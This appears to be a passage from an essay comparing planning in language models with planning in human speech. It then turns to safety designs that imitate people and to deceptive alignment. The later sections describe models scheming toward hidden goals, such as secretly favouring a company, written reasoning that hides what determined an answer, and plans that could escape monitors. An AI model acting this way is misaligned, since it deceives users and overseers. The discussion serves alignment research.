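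However, reading times don't measure how long someone prepares before speaking, and Sion warns that layers are successive transformations, not moments in time. If a model's prediction settles on a word halfway through the layers, the remaining layers still run. A more relevant test would be whether the prediction settles on "dog" at a later layer when the second noun in "The dog and the boat are above the kite" is replaced with a harder one.

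### Distractors and steering

Researchers can't edit a speaker's thoughts the way they edit a model's hidden states, so they use distractor words instead. This resembles steering, since in both cases researchers push the speaker or model towards a word from outside and check whether this affects what it produces.

When a distractor word delays a speaker, the delay is evidence of a plan she had made herself, while successful steering shows that a model would use such a plan if it had one. "Sword" delays a speaker only if she has already begun selecting "arrow", but steering can force a word on a model that was not preparing it, as when Hanna and Ameisen's models wrote "day" over and over.

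A closer copy of the distractor experiment would steer a model weakly towards "sword" where it would normally go on to write "arrow", and measure whether the words before "arrow" become less probable. If steering towards an unrelated word has less effect, the model was probably already preparing "arrow".

### Decoding words from the brain

The human counterpart of a probe is a classifier trained on brain recordings. Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding words during sentence production*, worked with ten patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients first named six cartoon characters, one at a time. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the brain activity for each name, then applied them to recordings of the same patients describing scenes in whole sentences.

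The question before each scene encouraged either an active answer, such as "The chicken poked Dracula", or a passive one, such as "Dracula was poked by the chicken". In active sentences, the classifiers mostly detected each noun while the patient was saying it. In passive sentences, they detected both nouns throughout, so the brain activity seems to have contained "chicken" while the patient was still saying "Dracula".

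These classifiers have an advantage over most probes on language models. They were trained on people naming a single character, so they couldn't learn to infer "chicken" from the rest of the sentence. Patients saw both characters in the active trials too, so seeing the chicken can't fully explain the result. But the classifiers may have detected the idea of a chicken rather than the word. Patients may also have kept both characters in mind because passive sentences are harder. Researchers could build a similar probe for a language model by training it on the model naming single objects and then testing it for those names in the model's sentences.

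Brain recordings are also much noisier than hidden states, which researchers can read exactly. *From Thought to Action* (2025) decodes letters, words and context from magnetic recordings made outside the head during language production, with scores that peaked at R = 0.17 for words and 0.13 for context. Failing to find a later word in such recordings is very weak evidence that the person hasn't prepared it.

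### Describing a picture and continuing a prompt

In most experiments on speakers, a picture determines what the speaker has to convey. If a harder second noun delays the start of the sentence, the delay comes from preparing to name an object the speaker already meant to mention. Prompts that ask a model for a story or poem leave the content open. Steering a couplet towards ending in "light" may change what the line is about as well as its last word, so the researcher can't easily tell whether the model planned the word or the topic. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" is closer to a picture because it leaves little choice about the meaning.

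People also anticipate words they have no plan to say, which further complicates the comparison. A reader who sees "Someone who handles financial records is an" expects "accountant", just as a speaker may have the word ready. Psycholinguists can study readers and speakers separately. But a language model uses the same mechanism for reading and writing, as Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) point out in *Production and Perception in LLMs*.

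In one study, researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then calculated how probable the same words would have been after other prompts. Asking the model to judge the poem changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request to write it. Yet the new probabilities correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher, so the model predicts a poem's words in much the same way whether it is judging the poem or writing it.

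If the model reads its own poem after the original prompt, its hidden states are the same as when it wrote the poem, so a probe gives the same result in both cases. A later word that a probe decodes from the hidden states could therefore reflect a reader's expectation as easily as a speaker's plan, unless an intervention shows that the representation of that word affects the words in between.

### How upcoming words affect present ones in speech

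In *Back to the Future*, Shiva Upadhye and Richard Futrell study natural speech, using a language model only as a measuring instrument. They call their measure of how much the later words help to predict the present one conditional pointwise mutual information, or conditional PMI:

conditional PMI = log [ p(word | words before and after) / p(word | words before) ]

Suppose that in "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", the earlier words give "send" a probability of 0.01 and the later words raise it to 0.2. The conditional PMI is then log 20, or about 3. It would be lower if the sentence ended with "across the river", which suits several other verbs. It is also low in "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", because the earlier words already make "send" easy to guess. It may even be negative for "gin" in "She poured the gin into her laptop".

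To estimate the probabilities, they trained a small GPT-2 model on transcripts of conversations. They moved one word of each utterance to the end, so that the model learned to predict it from the words on both sides. They analysed 435,795 words from other recorded conversations. A word lasted about 38 milliseconds less for each extra unit of conditional PMI, after controlling for the word's length and frequency and the speaker's pace. It lasted only 2 milliseconds less for each extra unit of predictability from the earlier words, also on a log scale.

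Upadhye and Futrell also studied 773 places where speakers replaced a wrong word. One speaker talked about the old guard "of the Soviet military", changed "military" to "government", and continued "completely roll over and disappear". The later words made "government" about 2.4 times as likely and "military" only 1.3 times as likely. Wrong words tended to be common and generally fitted the later words less well than their replacements did. One explanation they give is that speakers sometimes make too little use of their plan for the rest of the sentence when choosing a word.

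The errors are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. The speaker said "completely roll over" after correcting himself, so those words might fit "government" better even if he had not planned them when he said "military". Word durations don't have this problem, because a speaker finishes "send" before she says "through the mail". But like the errors, they may reflect her message rather than a word she has already chosen.

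Conditional PMI was better at predicting the errors, but a simpler measure explained durations better. The simpler measure compares the predictions from the later words alone with those from the earlier words alone. Upadhye and Futrell suspect that duration reflects several levels of planning at once, while word choice depends more on the particular context.

Researchers could also calculate conditional PMI for text written by a language model, but a high value would not be evidence of planning. The measure is symmetrical, so it can't distinguish a later word that influenced the choice of "send" from one that "send" influenced. A model that chose "send" at random and then continued sensibly would also produce sentences about the mail. In speech, word durations provide separate evidence, but written text has nothing equivalent.

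### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui ran a control that limits what we can conclude from couplets. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then trained probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token a given distance ahead, and tested them on the other 200. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only the frequency of each token.

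In the couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, and the probes at the line break predicted it far better. So the models don't always encode the eighth token ahead in a form that probes can read. A couplet is unusual because the first line already determines the sound of a particular later word. Success with rhyme shows what a model can prepare when the text requires it, but doesn't measure the model's normal planning scope. Comparing a model's couplets with people's descriptions of pictures would be misleading for the same reason.

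Part of the difference may arise because the probes had to distinguish among all the tokens that occur in ordinary text, whereas for couplets they could narrow the options to words that rhyme with the first line. A thousand passages is also a small training set for such a large vocabulary.

Sion argues that a probe's failure is evidence about that probe but does not prove that the information is absent. In one of his tests, a probe had to identify a path that a model had not chosen. It succeeded on 2% of the pairs of puzzles, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. The probe therefore missed information that was at least partly recoverable from the input.

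The result also depends on what researchers try to predict. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and divided the stories into events. They labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes predicted the type of an event at least four events ahead, and did so better than predictions based only on how often each type occurred. Successive events were on average 344 characters apart, so even the next event was usually well over eight tokens away.

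But the next event was the only one for which the probes clearly beat predictors given just the text so far. For later events, the probes may have learned what usually follows in that kind of story. A model can therefore have information about what happens next even when a probe cannot read the eighth word ahead, much as a speaker can know her next point before she has words for it.

### A test for speakers and models

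A common test should keep the message the same, change only a later word, and measure how far ahead the person or model settles on that word. Researchers could use British and American names for the same thing. For example, they could show a black dog chasing a lorry, with a flag beside the picture to indicate whether the listener is British or American. Speakers who know both names would say "The black dog is chasing the lorry" or "The black dog is chasing the truck". A question before the picture could fix the sentence structure, as in the experiment by Morgan and colleagues.

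The flag would change from British to American after the speaker had begun the sentence, but only on a small share of trials, so that speakers would have little reason to put off planning. The researchers would vary how many words remained before the noun. If the speaker still said "lorry", or hesitated before "truck", she had probably begun preparing the British name. The researchers would first have to measure how quickly people can respond to a new flag when naming the lorry alone, because if the flag changes too late, the speaker can't switch names in time, whatever she has planned.

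An open model that accepts pictures could do the same task, with the listener's nationality in the prompt. Partway through the model's sentence, researchers would replace the hidden states for the instruction with those from the American version. They would keep the hidden states at the last token before the answer and at the words already written, where a plan for "lorry" could be. They would then compare the probability of "lorry" at the end of the sentence with its probability when the model was given the American version from the start.

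The model might store only that the listener was British and choose the word at the last moment. To check this, the researchers would sometimes change the picture along with the nationality, replacing the lorry with a pushchair, which Americans call a stroller. A model that produced "pushchair" would have kept the original nationality, while one that still produced "lorry" would have kept the word. The same change of picture would work for people.

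If speakers and the model both kept "lorry" when the change came four words before the noun, but not when it came five words before, "four words ahead" would mean the same thing for both. If speakers kept the word and the model always switched to "truck", the model's choice of noun would be fixed later than the speakers' choice, even if a probe could detect "lorry" at the start of the sentence. A model that kept the word over a longer distance than speakers would have the wider planning scope for this kind of sentence.

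Both might also switch easily until just before the noun. That would agree with Griffin's finding that fluent speakers often choose their nouns one at a time, and it would suggest that the model does the same when nothing requires it to prepare the noun earlier. The researchers could test whether such a requirement makes a difference by repeating the test with "a lift" and "an elevator", where the article also depends on the flag.

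## What this means for AI designs that imitate people

Some researchers hope to make AI systems safe through imitation-bounded designs, in which the system is meant to reproduce human behaviour or reasoning without going beyond it. Three such proposals are based on very different assumptions about planning inside the system.

### Three proposals

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". These systems would follow the steps of human reasoning, but engineers could implement each step with a neural network or ordinary code. The systems must also not "leak", meaning that no unaccounted-for computation runs in the background. Users could then expect roughly human abilities and failures. Conjecture claims that we know much more about when human thinking works acceptably,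 not that people are always safe.

Training a model on human writing would not achieve this. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the logic of language models as entirely different from human thinking and recommends using them sparingly, as components. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) make cognitive emulation the last of five phases of Conjecture's work. One of their early inspirations was Voyager, in which GPT-4 played Minecraft only through short programs that it wrote and reused for harder tasks. People could read these programs.

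*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a simpler argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. An AI system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, so training it to imitate people well should prevent that behavior. The argument doesn't require the system to think like a person.

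In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of the world its training text came from. A user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask the model to predict what the researcher will have produced a year later. One danger is that the model predicts a malicious AI's output instead of a person's, so the user has to choose the description carefully.

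To predict the result, the model would have to work out roughly what happened during that year, possibly without writing any of it down. This proposal therefore relies on unwritten reasoning about the future. It also aims at slightly superhuman work, so the model isn't limited to what one person could plan.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Wu and colleagues used the same word for models that don't learn to prepare for later tokens, but a model can prepare for later tokens and still be myopic in Hubinger's sense. If it represents "accountant" early and uses this to predict that a human author would write "an", it is still making its best prediction of the next word. It would stop being myopic if it wrote "an" where the author would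 probably have written "a", in order to make the following word easier to predict, since fewer nouns can follow "an".

### From human outputs to human plans

It is tempting to think that imitation limits a system's planning as well as its behaviour. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The system reproduces human outputs.
2. So it reproduces human reasoning, or at least does not exceed it.
3. So its plans are no longer, and no more hidden, than a person's.

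None of the three proposals contains this argument in full, and Conjecture explicitly rejects inferring the second statement from the first. But that inference is easy to make about a system that learned from human writing and sounds like a person.

The first statement is roughly true of large models that have only had next-token training. Smaller models make mistakes that people don't. For example, two of the models in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment never wrote "an". The statement is also less true of models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well whether or not a person would have written them.

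The couplets are good evidence against the second statement. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready at the line break, the Qwen-3 models mostly looked for a rhyme near the end of the line, and Keith Holyoak found one in a dictionary. A reader who saw only the finished lines couldn't tell which method produced which rhyme, so learning to produce such lines doesn't force a model to use a human method. Similarly, Leela learned to predict the choices of a tree search without carrying out the search.

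The weaker version of the second statement, that the system at least doesn't exceed human reasoning, isn't true in general either. Someone writing a crossword can start with the answer and make up a clue for it. In the published puzzle the clue comes first, so a model predicting the answer has to solve the clue, which may be harder than writing it. Revised text creates the same kind of demand. Training can therefore reward a model for abilities the writers didn't need, though the model may not learn them.

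Even if the third statement is true, it offers little reassurance, because people can plan far ahead and hide their plans well. Aitor Mendiluze knew the end of his verse about 40 seconds before his audience did, and some people keep a goal secret for years.

The experiments so far don't show language models planning further ahead than this. Ma and Rui's probes found no useful information about the eighth token ahead in ordinary text, and most open models seem to prepare a rhyme only shortly before they need it. But these findings are about particular models and don't follow from the models having learned from people. A larger model trained on the same text might plan further.

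Researchers can read and change a model's hidden states, which they can't do with a speaker's thoughts, so a model's plans are less hidden from them than a person's. But someone who can only ask questions learns less about a model's plans than about a person's, since the models in Dong's study could hardly say in advance how long their answers would be.

If a designer wanted a system to plan no further ahead than a person does, they would also have to decide which person to match, and in what circumstances, since people plan less when they have to hurry.

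### Limits on behaviour and limits on reasoning

A behavioural bound limits what a system is likely to do, whatever happens inside it, so it doesn't require humanlike internals. A process bound does require them, because it limits how the system reaches its decisions, for example by requiring it to reason in steps that a person could follow.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a mathematical example of a behavioural bound. Their imitator starts out knowing nothing and can ask a demonstrator what to do, though it soon needs to ask much less often. They prove an upper limit on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The event could be anything dangerous, and the proof doesn't limit the imitator's reasoning. The result doesn't directly apply to a language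 model that learns from a fixed collection of text, because such a model has no demonstrator to ask.

| Proposal | Bound it needs | What it assumes about internal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Behaviour | The system may contain a planner, but the planner won't take over for its own ends |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Behaviour, and part of the process | The system predicts, and doesn't choose outputs to make later predictions easier |
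| Conjecture | Process | No unaccounted-for planning affects the result |

Planned rhymes don't weaken Cohen and Hutter's argument, because people plan rhymes too and the output is just a couplet. They are more of a problem for Conjecture if it uses language models as components. A component could settle on a result first and then write plausible steps towards it, as Claude did when it worked backwards from a suggested answer to a cosine problem.

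A system like Voyager reduces this problem because the component outputs a program. People can check what a short program does even if they don't know how the model came to write it. Checking the output helps less when a decision depends on judgement, such as which of two job applicants to hire, because the written reasons may be all that people can check.

A process bound also requires knowing how people think. Psychologists still disagree about how much of a chess expert's strength comes from recognising patterns and how much from searching ahead. Until they settle this, engineers can't fully check whether a program is good at chess for the same reasons as people.

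A behavioural bound is hard to verify because nobody can test a system in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if we know only that a model learned to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way in unfamiliar situations. So they also need the model to be a predictor on the inside. They list other things a powerful language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent seeking power. They expect a predictor to be easier to obtain than most alternatives because prediction is a simple objective.

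Cohen and Hutter's argument faces a similar objection. No person has had a realistic chance of total control over humanity, so human behaviour is weak evidence of what a person, or a good imitation of one, would do with that chance. They could reply that people don't know how to gain such control, so an imitator wouldn't produce a working plan for it either. That reply makes the system's safety depend partly on its not being much more capable than people, which is the weaker version of the second statement above.

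### A planner inside an imitator

Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve part of an imitator taking over the whole system for its own purposes. In one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the part that reasons this way would then discover that controlling people was the best way to achieve its ends.

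They reply that a planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator has to predict how someone would get computers manufactured. Its planner may work out which emails the person would send, but this does not send them. If the developers connect the imitator to an email account, it will send the emails, but they should still be the ones a person would have written.

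Leela is some evidence that a planner can be this narrow. Its look-ahead deals with chess moves and affects which move it plays, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it represents anything beyond the board. In the puzzles that Leela got wrong, other parts of the network even overrode the look-ahead. But Leela never had to predict people, so a broader planner would not have helped it.

Another objection is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals, and then pursues them once people are using it. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that this would happen in an imitator:

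- The planner's only use during training is to help predict what a person would do next. It has no reason to represent a world that continues after the prediction, or to think of itself as living on a computer on Earth.
- While it is behaving well, all the planner does is approve the output of the part that imitates people. A component that always said yes would do this equally well, so training should gradually turn the planner into something else.

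They admit that the second point is not conclusive and depends on the design of the network. Rofin and colleagues' experiments give another reason for caution. In their Othello model, features that didn't help with the next move still developed, largely because the same parameters were useful elsewhere. A planner that was useless in most contexts could survive in the same way if it helped the model in some others. This supports deceptive alignment only weakly, because training would still shape the planner for whatever made it useful.

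### Latent planning and scheming

Hanna and Ameisen connect latent planning with scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Other researchers have induced models to scheme in experiments and detected the scheming by reading the reasoning the models wrote before acting. This method might not work if the planning stayed in the hidden states.

Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and no general ability to plan. The models used one mechanism to choose "an" before "accountant" and another to write couplets, and a model could plan in one task but not the other. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to learn separately how to lead up to each kind of word, so it may do this only after exhausting easier ways to reduce its loss. If so, learning to plan rhymes doesn't also teach a model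 to plan a deception.

Choosing a rhyme is also much easier than pursuing a secret goal in a conversation. The first line of the couplet sets the sound, the rhyme comes about eight tokens later, and the plan is finished once the model has written the word. A model with a secret goal would have to keep working towards it over thousands of tokens, adjust to whatever the user says, predict what the user will notice, and sometimes give up an immediate advantage to avoid suspicion, none of which the rhyme experiments tested.

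On the other hand, a scheming model may not need a long latent plan. Suppose a model tends to recommend one company's products whenever it can do so without being obvious. It could work out each sentence based on the conversation so far, without storing the sentences to come. A researcher looking for words planned far in advance would find none, even though the model was pursuing a hidden goal. The lack of long-range planning in small models is therefore only limited evidence that they can't scheme.

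Such a goal would be harder to find than a rhyme because no single word would reveal it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as making a certain suggestion. Researchers would find a direction in the hidden states that represents the action and then trace which features contributed to it. They could first try this on an open model that they had trained to secretly favour a company. If the method failed to reveal that goal, it would be unlikely to reveal one they didn't know about.

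### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on latent planning comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so it can't settle how the most capable models of 2026 plan. In the open models, planning generally increased with size, so larger models may plan more. Researchers can't easily check this, because Hanna and Ameisen's method needs transcoders, which researchers lack for most large models, and developers keep many of the best models private.

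Newer models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes instead of from the correct text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on the model to plan, as does rewarding early words that lead to a good result.

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their argument to such systems. They contrast imitators, which are trained to be as humanlike as possible, with long-term planning agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible and which they consider a serious danger. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues write in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive base model. Such a model is partly an imitator and partly an agent.

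The usual way to keep the two models close is a penalty on the difference between their outputs, called the KL divergence. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The sum runs over all possible answers.

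Suppose the base model gives a certain manipulative answer one time in a thousand, because people occasionally write such things. A model that always gives this answer has a KL divergence from the base model of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, so training favors the change if it raises the average reward by more than that. The new model's answer is still something a person might write, though no person would write it every time.

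Cohen and colleagues show that this kind of penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base model is an idealised predictor of a trusted person. The penalty also applies only to the probabilities of outputs, so a model could plan further ahead in its hidden states without increasing the penalty, as long as its outputs stayed about as likely as before.

### Reading what a model writes

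Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it. Experiments in which researchers caught models scheming show that this text can be informative.

But the text can leave out what determined the answer. Maar and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Chen and colleagues reported the same problem in newer reasoning models in 2025. Maar and colleagues count such justifications as implicit planning, because the model must already have been considering the answer when it wrote the explanation.

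Monitoring a model's text should work best for plans with more dependent steps than the model has layers, because the model has to write something down to complete them. A short plan, such as arguing for an answer the user seems to want, fits in the hidden states and may leave no trace in the text. Even when the model writes down an intermediate result of a long plan, it may not state what the result is for.

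Written reasoning that looks human is therefore not enough to establish a process bound. Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating models as predictors. They argue that trusting a model's written reasoning means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting at each token, and that a model could write the steps of a careful researcher while predicting someone who only wants to appear careful.
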